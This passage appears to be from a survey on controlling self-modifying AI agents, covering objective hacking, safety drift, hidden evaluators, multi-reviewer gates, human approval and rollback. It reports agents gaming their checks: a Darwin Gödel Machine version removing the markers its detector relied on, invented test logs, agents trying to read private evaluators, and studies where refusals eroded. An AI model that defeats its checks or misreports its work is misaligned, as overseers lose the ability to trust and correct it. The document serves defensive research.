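Selection intervals give an overseer the least control. In the original form of population-based training, the networks reach their checkpoints at different times, so the whole population never pauses at once for inspection. An overseer can still reconstruct which networks copied which, as Jaderberg and colleagues did by drawing family trees. Such a tree might show that the whole population descends from one early winner.

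Keeping the evaluator fixed within an epoch makes scores comparable and limits how often the goal can change. In most of the main Red Queen runs, with a budget of 12,288 evaluations, doubling allows at most 14 checkpoints, few enough for a person to review every new evaluator. The overseer has to interpret scores carefully, because a drop after a checkpoint may mean only that the new reviewer is stricter. Coders' test results can be compared across epochs. Paper writers have no such measure, so Iacob and colleagues chose the best writer from each epoch and then had an outside panel compare them.

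Only the governance checkpoint is designed to let someone refuse a change that scores well. Its protection depends on which changes have to wait for it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a new evaluator has to wait for the checkpoint, but a new workspace can become a parent mid-epoch, and its meta agent can start editing descendants immediately.

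## How selection rewards cheating and removes safety behaviour

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, and this can go wrong in two ways. In objective hacking, a version raises its score by corrupting or exploiting the measure instead of doing the task. In safety drift, the measure works but leaves out something that matters, and later versions gradually lose it.

Suppose a coding agent asks a person before it deletes files outside its project. One candidate rewrites the scoring script so that every test passes, which is objective hacking. Another stops asking for permission, which saves time, and it fixes more bugs. This is a step in safety drift. Scoring both candidates again with a clean copy of the script would expose the first one's cheating but not the second one's safety drift, because the second is in fact better at fixing bugs.

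### Early cases of objective hacking

EURISKO, Lenat's program that altered its own rules, gave each rule a numerical worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why at first, but he eventually found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He settled on a small protected core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

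Whether an exploit counts as objective hacking depends on what the user wants. Lenat also used EURISKO to design fleets for a naval war game. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was a good solution because Lenat wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been useless in a study of real warships.

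*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms, describes an experiment with GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. The experiment scored each program by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

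Selection can reward cheating by programs that have no concept of it, such as GenProg's. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the files would have protected the other candidates' scores, but the program that deleted its copy would still have got full marks, because the scoring function treated a missing target as a perfect match.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment

When a language model writes the mutations, an edit that defeats the measure can look like ordinary engineering. The clearest example comes from an experiment where Zhang and colleagues tried to make their agents more honest about using tools.

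The researchers had noticed that when the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet became very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log, the agent reported that six tests of a Django component had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each test had verified, but it had not run any of them. Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log becomes part of the agent's context, so the agent later proceeds as if its code had passed the tests.

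To detect this, the researchers had the harness insert markers into the log whenever it really ran a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If there were none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others.

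The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and ran the search for 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without objective hacking, but it only partly solved the problem. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried several remedies, one of which deleted an invented tool call from the model's text when the harness found that no tool had run. Deleting the call removes what the detector looks for, but it can also keep false test results out of the agent's later context.

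Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them. The new code recorded tool calls in a different format, and a comment described this as using a structured format instead of text markers. The detector found no markers, so the agent got a perfect score even though the model could still invent tool calls.

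The code does not show whether the model meant to defeat the detector or just to tidy the log, and selection would treat both the same. In a champion-challenger contest, version 114 would have beaten version 96, and the system would have discarded the real improvement in favour of the fake one.

### What a lineage record can and cannot do

Sakana AI says the researchers discovered the hack because the lineage record showed that the agent with the perfect score had removed the markers. The company adds that preventing such cheating needs more work.

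A lineage record cannot prevent cheating by itself because nothing in the selection step reads it. Version 114 received its score as soon as the tests finished, and a version with a high score can have children before anyone inspects its code. A reviewer also has to know where to look. A perfect score after two changes would look suspicious, but a hack that raised the score from 1.0 to 1.2 might not. Even a careful reviewer might approve a new log format without knowing that the detector depended on the old one.

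With 150 iterations, people can read every change. If a search produced thousands of versions, they would need some way to choose which changes to read, and they probably wouldn't prioritize a cheat that looks like routine maintenance. Once someone finds a hack, the record still shows which later versions inherited it.

### Why a safety rule has no special status

A safety rule written into an agent's harness is code like any other, a point that *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Selection does not favour keeping a safety property unless the score rewards it.

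Selection can remove a rule that lowers the score. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks with a permission check and 55% without it, and a candidate is promoted only if it solves more of 60 tasks than the current champion. A candidate without the check beats a champion that has it about 68% of the time, while a candidate that restores the check beats a champion without it only about 26% of the time. The check is also easier to remove than to restore, because an edit can delete it by accident but restoring it takes some care.

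Even a rule that doesn't lower the score can disappear. Suppose each promoted change has a 2% chance of breaking the permission check, and no task triggers the check. After 50 promotions, the chance that the check still works is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. A similar fault in the editing tool would lower the score, so selection would tend to remove it.

Selection is most likely to remove checks whose benefits fall outside the benchmark, such as those that protect somebody else's files. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that selection systematically eliminates tools for validating inputs, filtering outputs and checking permissions, because these add delays or block some tasks. This claim is too broad. One string-replacement tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote for itself validates its input by checking that the old text appears exactly once in the file before replacing it. This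 prevents mistakes that would make the agent fail benchmark tasks.

Their account of safety loss is also theoretical, as they acknowledge. Their experiments test deliberate attacks instead. In Hermes, an open-source framework for self-evolving agents, the security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that used the agent's own update process. This shows that a safeguard can fail to cover the route by which an agent changes itself, but not that selection would remove the safeguard.

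### What researchers have measured

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call this misevolution. Three of their experiments have clear before-and-after figures:

| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
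| Memory, after three rounds of coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of past cases, written by the researchers | Actions against the interests of the user or business | 0% | 71.8% |

The workflow experiment comes closest to the kind of selection described so far. A system called AFlow searched for better ways to organise calls to a language model, using scores on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them in a final step. On harmful requests, that step tended to favour more detailed answers. In one case, it favoured code that actually communicated with an attacker's server over a simulation that only printed text. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

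Making three attempts at each request may explain much of the fall in refusals. If the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were also independent, that would happen 0.363<sup>3</sup>, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a search that rewards any answer that works could easily weaken refusals without changing the model.

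In the coding-memory experiment, an agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. The experiment compared an agent with this memory to one with none, so part of the fall could come from adding any long text about coding.

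The other memory experiment tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included a history of earlier actions and feedback on them. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories for the test, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often such histories arise in use.

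They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This is closer to objective hacking than to safety drift, since the agent learned to use refunds to raise a rating that was supposed to measure good service.

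Changes to weights tended to reduce safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated coding tasks, and every one became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined during the run. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models under two training methods. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75% after 500 steps, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps before the rates levelled off.

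*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that agents became less safe even when they learned only from benign tasks. The main cause was their experience of carrying out tasks, and a stronger emphasis on execution made their behaviour less safe.

Shao and colleagues tested agents' tool use with 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent first did something harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a tool for it. It then received a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive that might write files outside the intended folder. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The researchers also hid malicious code in projects that an agent might adopt as tools, and even the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. These results are worrying, but they show careless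 tool use rather than a loss of safety, because the experiments did not compare the agents with earlier, safer versions.

Lin and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that selection erodes safety tooling. None of its experiments tests that claim or follows a line of agents that rewrite their own code through many promotions to see whether a written safety rule survives. Researchers have measured losses of safety after self-training, memory accumulation and workflow optimisation, but the claim that an agent's code gradually loses its safeguards still rests mainly on argument.

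### Adding safety to the score

The obvious remedy is to reward safe behaviour. If S is the share of tasks an agent solves and V the share of safety tests on which it behaves unsafely, the score could be

S − λV

where λ sets how much safety counts. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and behaves unsafely in 2% of tests, while agent B solves 60% and behaves unsafely in 10%. With λ = 1, B wins by 50 points to 48. With λ = 2, A wins by 46 to 40. But for any fixed λ, a large enough gain in success can pay for more unsafe behaviour.

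A separate limit avoids this trade. If promotion requires V to be at most 2%, B fails no matter how many tasks it solves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, also separates evidence that a change is useful from permission to adopt it. It cautions that passing the safety condition shows only that a change complies with the controls someone thought to include. A limit also allows unsafe behaviour to increase up to that limit, so an agent that starts at 0.5% could quadruple its rate and still pass.

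The tool-use experiment tested this remedy on a small scale, because its score directly rewarded honest behaviour. It produced a partial fix, but also a version that scored higher by defeating the detector. Adding safety to the score can therefore turn safety drift into objective hacking if the agent can alter what the safety test measures. The score must also count ordinary tasks, or an agent could score well by refusing everything.

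### Hiding the tests

A test is harder for an agent to exploit when the agent cannot see it. Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, though they give no rates for the comparison. Hiding the code did not stop version 114, because the markers were in the agent's own code and it could remove them without seeing the function that searched for them.

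Evolution can defeat a hidden test without any model reading code. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the researcher Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused at each mutation, tested the new organism in isolation, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed the tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

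Repeating such a test has limited value. That organism would pass ten independent tests about 0.1% of the time, but one that performed the tasks in one run out of 20 would pass all ten about 60% of the time. Selection against frequent misbehaviour can therefore leave rare misbehaviour in place. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the real run and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

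The equivalent for an AI agent would be to monitor what it does in actual use as well as in tests. This is much harder when unsafe behaviour has no simple measure like a replication rate.

### Keeping refusals and failures

An agent can drift towards unsafe behaviour if its memory stores only what worked. In the refund example, the agent remembered the high rating but had no record of the cost to the business. Chen and colleagues propose that a lesson from one episode should become a general rule only if the system has kept the evidence against it. They suggest that discarding counterexamples could cause safety drift, but do not present this as a finding.

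*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that giving agents records of past refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too often. Each record should therefore include the reason for the refusal and examples of similar requests that the agent rightly accepted. Otherwise the agent may learn only that refusing is usually correct.

Shao and colleagues tried a simpler correction, telling the agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. In the coding-memory experiment, this raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. In the cases with misleading histories, unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in the evolved workflow raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%. None of these corrections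 restored the original level of safety.

A warning worked better on tools from outside. When the researchers told agents to assess a project's safety before adopting it, refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% with another. The agents still didn't refuse about three in ten malicious projects. These rates also don't measure how many harmless projects the agents would reject.

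### Testing each version against the original

Safety drift is easy to miss if the system compares each version only with its parent. Suppose the original agent refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the promotion rule accepts a drop of up to three points from parent to child. If each promotion lowers the rate by two points, every one passes, and the rate is 78% after ten promotions. Applying the same limit to the drop from the original would block the second promotion, when the rate reaches 94%.

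Lin and colleagues argue that a safety audit has to examine the lineage, not just the latest change. A comparison with the original is also easier to interpret when scores are noisy. On 200 harmful requests, a two-point drop means four more failures, which could be chance, but a 20-point drop means 40.

How often a system is tested also matters. A test at round 50 of the simulated customer service would have missed the sudden change that followed. Shao and colleagues tested regularly to observe such declines, not to block changes, so their results support repeated testing for detecting safety drift but don't show how well testing would prevent it.

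Once the test decides promotions, it becomes another target of selection. Suppose a candidate must refuse at least 95 of 100 harmful requests to pass, and each candidate's true refusal rate is 90%. Each has about a 6% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 30 passes is about 83%. Reusing the same requests also makes the test less reliable, as with any benchmark, so developers could keep a second set that plays no part in promotion and use it to check whether the first is still reliable. The agent must be unable to alter either set or the code that scores them.

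The original version is also a limited standard. The agent in the workflow experiment refused only 36.3% of harmful requests before any optimisation, so matching that rate would not make a later version safe. A later version may also have abilities that the original lacked. If it gains a tool for sending files over a network, tests written for the original might not check whether it would send private data. Developers need to test the new ability before promoting that version, even though the original has no score to compare with.

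## Limits on what the system may change, and review before promotion

A safety test does not work if the agent can rewrite it or approve its own changes. Developers therefore restrict what a self-modifying agent can access, and they have something other than the part that proposed a change decide whether to accept it.

### Separating proposal from approval

An agent that writes, tests and accepts its own changes can approve a faulty one without cheating, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the code and the test. For example, it might write a string-replacement command that wrongly changes every matching string, and a test that expects this result, so the test would pass. Someone who wrote the test from a description of the intended behaviour would have caught the mistake. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed,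 calls such a process "recursively self-confirming".

The preprint's remedy is to require two separate approvals. Write R<sub>n</sub> for the current version and C for the candidate. Q is 1 if the candidate passes every automatic check, and A is 1 if a person authorises it. Then

R<sub>n+1</sub> = C if Q = 1 and A = 1; otherwise R<sub>n+1</sub> = R<sub>n</sub>

The agent can recommend a promotion, but the recommendation alone changes nothing.

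Wei, Guan and colleagues similarly bar a candidate from changing the final assessment, which covers the scoring, the checks on the outcome and the records that determine the result. A candidate may change its own internal critics, such as a routine that rereads a patch before submission. The records need protection too, because an agent that can't alter the tests might still edit the file that lists their results.

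### Restricting what the agent can reach

Separating proposal from approval works only if the part that proposes changes can't access the part that approves them. The table shows the usual restrictions, applied to a coding agent that edits itself.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Changes to files on the host machine | Damage to anything inside the sandbox |
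| Time and spending limits | Endless loops and runaway bills | Harm that is quick and cheap |
| Restricted network access | Sending private files to an unknown server | Sending them through a permitted server |
| Read-only evaluator | Rewriting the tests or the scoring script | Reading the tests and writing code that suits only those |
| Protected files | Deleting a permission check | Editing other code so that it never calls the check |
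| Stop command outside the agent | Disabling the command by editing code | Harm done before anyone uses it |

The Darwin Gödel Machine used the first three. Besides the sandboxing and time limits described earlier, its agents had limited resources and limited network access, and they could change only their own Python code. Its designers monitored the code changes, but a new version could enter the archive without anyone's approval. They suggest future research on a part that the system cannot modify and that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Isolation has failed in practice, so it is safer to plan for any single layer to fail.

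The strength of a restriction also depends on where it is enforced. An instruction in a prompt is weak because the model can ignore it, as it did when version 114 removed the detection markers. A check in the agent's own code is stronger, but the loop may remove it. A check in a separate program that the agent has no permission to change doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Wei, Guan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and only for a limited time. They add that an agent must not gain the authority to use a capability just by creating it. For example, an agent that writes itself a tool for uploading files would still need separate permission to upload anything. For robots, they would keep emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks outside the part of the system that can be modified.

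### How Ouroboros reviews its own changes

Ouroboros, the coding agent that maintains its own harness while in use, has the most fully documented controls of this kind. Razzhigaev and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A launcher starts the agent, supervises its processes and handles the emergency stop. The agent's code, which includes its tools, prompts, memory handling and main loop, is in a separate repository that the agent can edit.

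The owner chooses one of three permission modes:

- Light: the agent cannot edit its own repository.
- Advanced: the agent can edit ordinary code but not the governance files.
- Pro: the agent can also edit protected files, subject to review.

A change that the mode allows then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code runs preliminary checks on the version number, data boundaries and code size.
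2. The system takes a fingerprint of the proposed change.
3. Several language models review the change. If too few of them return a review to make up a quorum, the system cannot record a clean pass.
4. The system takes the fingerprint again and aborts if it differs from the first.
5. The change enters the repository as a commit.

The second fingerprint stops the agent from committing code that differs from what the reviewers approved. Without it, the agent could add a thirteenth line to a 12-line bug fix after approval. Any new edit also cancels the reviews already collected, so the agent must resubmit the whole change. The quorum keeps a missing review from counting as approval when a model call fails or times out. The paper does not give the size of the panel or of the quorum.

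The owner can also turn on an extra reviewer that examines the whole repository. This reviewer might notice that a harmless-looking edit stops another file from calling a permission check. It runs only in the max setting, while the panel that reviews the change itself also runs in the cheaper low setting.

The reviewers judge each change against a constitution, a document of numbered principles that the system reloads from disk during every task. The agent cannot delete or demote the first five principles. One of these forbids it to bypass review and gives the operator the final say on shutdown, rollback and replacement. The constitution works partly as a prompt, so its influence depends on how well the models follow it. The code that blocks ordinary edits to the document works whether or not the models follow it.

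Ouroboros can also divide a task among several copies of itself. A copy that writes code works in an isolated folder. The parent agent checks where each patch came from and whether it touches protected files, and only the parent can commit the result to the live system.

The boundary between proposer and reviewer is weaker than the one around the launcher, because the review code is in the repository that the agent edits. The constitution requires a plan review before any change to the limits on review. In pro mode, however, the current reviewers could approve an edit that weakens later reviews.

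### The operator's channel

Operators can stop the agent without the reviewers by sending a command through a private, authenticated channel. The supervisor reads the command before the agent does and ends all of the agent's processes. If the command went through the agent first, it might fail because of a bug in the agent's message handling, even if the agent had no tendency to resist.

The same channel carries tasks, budget controls and the choice of language model. The agent's ordinary tools cannot raise the spending limit. Members of the public talk to the agent through other channels, where it can use only a short list of tools. Their messages cannot directly trigger a commit, a restart or a shell command. They can still influence the code by persuading the agent that something needs fixing, but any such change must go through review.

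The researchers also report isolation failures in their own benchmark runs. In early tests, the agent had access to the operator's home directory, so repeated attempts at a task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. In another test, resetting a virtual machine changed its address, and agents working in parallel could act on the wrong machine. The researchers corrected both faults but acknowledge that the first fix, which directs files to separate folders, is not a full sandbox.

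### The 161-day deployment

The longest documented deployment of Ouroboros is an agent called Hope. By 6 August 2026, it had run for 161 days, communicated with about 3,600 people and handled 222,474 public messages. It made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and its repository gained 1,085 self-modification commits, 94.2% of them written by the agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues give a "recent" block rate of 63.5% and report no recorded episode of the agent resisting shutdown.

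One change came after people complained that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Another change addressed the agent's deep self-reviews, which kept failing because it gave the model too much text at once. The agent wrote a routine that selects a limited amount of code, giving priority to files with many connections to others. This was a sensible repair, but it also let the agent influence which code gets reviewed. A routine of this kind might leave out a rarely used safety check because it has few connections.

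The block rate is hard to interpret because the paper does not define "recent". If reviewers had blocked 63.5% of attempts throughout, 1,522 attempts would have produced about 556 commits, roughly half the actual number. If each commit came from one attempt, at most 29% of all attempts failed. Reviewers may have become stricter, the agent's proposals may have become worse, or the two totals may count different things.

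Reviewers with a high block rate might reject many harmless edits and still approve a dangerous one. Researchers could test the reviewers' accuracy by submitting changes known to be good or bad and measuring how many of each they block.

Hope also kept a register of recurring failures, which listed 40 kinds of failure and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per kind. The totals do not separate recurrences before a repair from those after it.

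The absence of resistance to shutdown is reassuring, but the paper does not report how many times anyone tested the stop command. Even after 20 shutdowns without resistance, the true resistance rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. In one incident, most of the agent's uncommitted work disappeared, and a rescue mechanism started before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms may evolve with the agent, but the supervisor must keep the power to halt or replace it.

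### Why one lineage is weak evidence

Hope's record does not show that the safeguards work, because nobody ran a comparable agent without them. The agent may have behaved well because the reviewers blocked harmful changes, or because it never proposed any. Harmful changes may also have gone unnoticed.

Suppose one in five unprotected agents would do something seriously harmful within 161 days. A single agent with useless safeguards would then have an 80% chance of a clean record. Ten such agents would all have clean records only about 11% of the time, so ten clean records would be much better evidence that the safeguards work. The 1,085 commits don't provide the same evidence as more agents would, because each builds on the same earlier code and most come from the same agent.

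A proper experiment would start several copies from the same version, give them similar work, and remove one safeguard from some of them. Those copies would need strong isolation, which would make the experiment expensive and less like real use. Razzhigaev and colleagues list the single lineage among their study's limitations. Their benchmark results don't make up for this, because they turned self-modification off for those runs.

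### A separation of powers

A controlled comparison does exist for one part of the problem, which is whether the proposing agent should be able to see how the evaluator works. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, describe EvoTrias, a system that evolves programs but does not rewrite itself. It assigns three decisions to separate parts:

- Governance chooses which earlier programs the next attempt builds on, and which lessons from past attempts it receives.
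- Proposal is a coding agent that writes the new program in whatever way it likes.
- Judgment runs a private evaluator and returns only whether the program is valid, its score and some summary measures.

Hooks enforce these boundaries. A hook is a small program that runs automatically when a particular event occurs, in this case just before the agent uses a tool. It checks the request and can block it. In one run on a circle-packing problem, an agent tried to read the evaluator's source file, although its prompt prohibited this. The hook blocked the request and returned the reason to the agent. In another, an agent tried to open the results of an attempt that Governance had not shared with it, and the hook blocked that request too.

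The system also takes the score from the evaluator's own file and does not accept one from the agent. Similarly, if the part that starts new agents launches more than the task budget allows, the extra agents receive no task.

If a rule in the hooks crashes, the system logs the error and skips that rule so that it doesn't disable the rest. But if the rule that guards the evaluator crashes, the request it was checking might go ahead under the coding agent's ordinary permissions. A stricter design would refuse any request it could not check, but then a bug in a rule would stop legitimate work.

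Ai and colleagues also examined five versions of rival systems and found that none kept the evaluator's source code private. One of these systems, CORAL, blocked one file-reading tool from a private folder but let the agent run shell commands, which can also read files.

### What the separation changed

The researchers ran three setups with and without access to the evaluator's source code to measure the effect of hiding it. The task was to write a program that filters noise from a signal. They scored the resulting programs on the evaluator's original cases and on new ones with different kinds of signal and noise.

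| Setup | Original cases, source readable | Original cases, source private | New cases, source readable | New cases, source private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.793 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | 0.803 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.741 |

Access to the source raised the score on the original cases by an average of 0.093, but by only 0.009 on the new ones. A promotion rule based only on the original cases would therefore have greatly overstated how much these programs improved on unfamiliar signals. The source contained both the scoring rule, which can help an agent understand the task, and the fixed test cases, which a program can be fitted to. This may be why the single CORAL agent gained 0.066 on the new cases. The other two setups each lost 0.020, but with only three runs per setting, a difference that small could be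 chance.

These results support hiding test cases while telling the agent clearly what the task requires. On the circle-packing problem, which has only one case to solve, access to the source changed the score by less than 1%.

Another experiment tested the separation of Governance from Proposal. In one version, Governance chose the starting programs and the lessons to keep, and in the other, the coding agent made these choices itself. Over three runs of each, the separated version scored 0.760 on signal filtering, compared with 0.639 for the combined version, and 2.634 on circle packing, compared with 2.625. The combined version also used 19–28% more tokens, because its agent kept rereading a growing history. So this safeguard didn't slow the search down.

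These experiments measured overfitting and cost in a system whose own code stays fixed, and none of them tested harmful changes. An agent that rewrites its harness might also try to change the hooks, so the hooks would need to be in the part it cannot edit. Wei, Guan and colleagues note that even a fully protected evaluator does not prevent gaming.

### Changes that need a person's approval

Automatic checks are least suited to changes in the controls themselves. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of software built around language models, would require human approval before any change to the following takes effect:

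- permission boundaries, such as letting the agent write outside its project
- network access, such as adding a server to the permitted list
- the handling of credentials, such as giving a new tool a password or access key
- deployment, such as releasing new versions to every user at once
- the requirements for human review, such as exempting small changes

They would also have the system test every change to the harness in a sandbox, compare it with the old version on a fixed set of tests, and record the reason for it. Those steps can show that the agent still fixes bugs, but not whether it should be given a new password. The last item on the list protects the others, because an agent that could relax the review rules could change its permissions without asking anyone.

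ADAAD's promotion gate also requires human sign-off for critical changes. Ouroboros is more permissive. If its owner chooses pro mode, a change to a governance file can take effect after review by models alone. Fu and colleagues' rule would require a person to approve that change if it affected permissions or review.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* reports a small trial in which an agent needed human approval to change its own supporting software. The agent ran for seven cycles without network access and could propose at most one change per cycle. Before building a change, it had to record what it expected to happen and what result would count as failure. Four changes passed the checks and were approved, one failed, and the agent found nothing worth changing in the last two cycles.

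The failed cycle exposed a fault in the integrity check, which treated some files as permanently fixed although the system had legitimate reasons to update them. After human review, later cycles used a corrected check, and the failed result stayed on record. Another cycle added a tool that compares the agent's reports of its resource use and side effects with the files it produced.

One person designed the rules, ran the trial and approved every promotion. In the seven cycles, that person never rejected a change that had passed the automatic checks. The trial therefore shows that a loop can include human approval and can stop when it finds nothing to improve, but it doesn't show that human review caught anything the automatic checks had missed.

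### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding more model reviewers helps less if they all miss the same faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes, and any one of them can block a change. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of harmful changes get past all three. Now suppose each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but 10% of harmful changes are of a kind that none of them recognises, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. About 10% of harmful changes then get past all three, more than 12 times as many.

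Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers can share blind spots with the agent, but they don't measure how often this happens. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more. Fu and colleagues describe AgentCoder, a system in which one model writes tests without relying on another model's code, and an ordinary script runs them. In another system, CANDOR, three model reviewers check the expected results of tests against a written description of the task, so that faulty code doesn't mislead them. Either approach could have caught the mistaken test for the string-replacement command. Ordinary code can also enforce simple rules, such as refusing any edit to a protected file, without sharing a language model's blind spots, but it cannot detect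 a harmful change that no rule describes.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Human reviewers can judge changes independently, but their time is limited. Hope made about nine and a half reviewed attempts a day. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take one person just over three hours a day, and 100 such agents would need about 40 people working eight-hour days. Hope's code had grown to 175,755 lines, so judging how a change would affect the rest of the system could take much longer than 20 minutes. Wei, Guan and colleagues warn that users may lose track of changes as they accumulate, and that temporary workarounds can become standing rules.

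Human review is more manageable if only the kinds of change that Fu and colleagues list need approval. If 5% of Hope's attempts were of those kinds, a person would have to review about one every two days. Automatic checks could reject broken changes first, leaving more time for the rest.

The system then needs a way to decide which changes belong on the list. A rule based on file names is predictable, but it can miss an edit to an ordinary file that stops the agent from using a protected one. A language model might detect that effect, but it could miss the same problems as the model that wrote the change. A cautious design would therefore send doubtful cases to a person and keep the current version running until that person decides. This would slow the loop down, but developers would have to accept the delay for the approval to work as a check.

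## Rolling back a bad change

Some bad changes will get past every reviewer, and people will notice them only after they take effect. The system then needs a rollback to an earlier accepted version. An archive can supply that version, but a program that has run for a while has usually changed things other than its own code.

### Undoing changes that did not pay off

Schmidhuber built a self-modifying system around rollback in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm keeps a change only while the system earns reward faster than it did before the change. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the full procedure. The system chooses its actions by a set of rules called a policy, and some of those actions alter the policy. Before each alteration, the system saves the old values on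 a stack, which returns the newest entry first. It periodically checks whether each surviving change was followed by faster reward.

Write R(t) for the total reward up to the present time t, and t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on for the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. The criterion is

R(t) / t < [R(t) − R(t<sub>1</sub>)] / (t − t<sub>1</sub>) < [R(t) − R(t<sub>2</sub>)] / (t − t<sub>2</sub>) < …

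Suppose the total reward is 100 at time 100. The system changed itself at time 60, when its total was 50, and again at time 80, when its total was 80. Its average rewards per unit of time are:

- since the start: 100 / 100 = 1.0
- since the change at time 60: 50 / 40 = 1.25
- since the change at time 80: 20 / 20 = 1.0

The rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 60, so the algorithm undoes the later change and restores the policy from just before it. The earlier change stays, because 1.25 is more than 1.0.

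If the system earned nothing between times 100 and 120, the rate since time 60 would fall to 0.83 (50 / 60), the same as the rate since the start (100 / 120), and the algorithm would undo the earlier change too. That change might have been a good one, and the tasks might have become harder. The algorithm can't detect this, because it has no record of how the old policy would have done over the same period.

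The reward rate since a change includes all the reward the system received after later changes. A change that only makes later improvements easier therefore gets credit for them, much as a version gets credit for its descendants in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) called the method "waiting to be re-discovered".

The policy can also learn when to run the check. This helps when rewards arrive late, but it lets the system postpone its own assessment. Reward is the only standard, so a change that raises it by corrupting how it is measured can survive every check. Even a successful undo restores only the policy, and doesn't recover the elapsed time or reverse the system's effects on its surroundings.

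### What a restored version leaves changed

The same problem affects an agent whose developers keep every version of its code. Suppose version 12 of a coding agent turns out to be faulty, and its owner restores the code of version 11 but nothing else:

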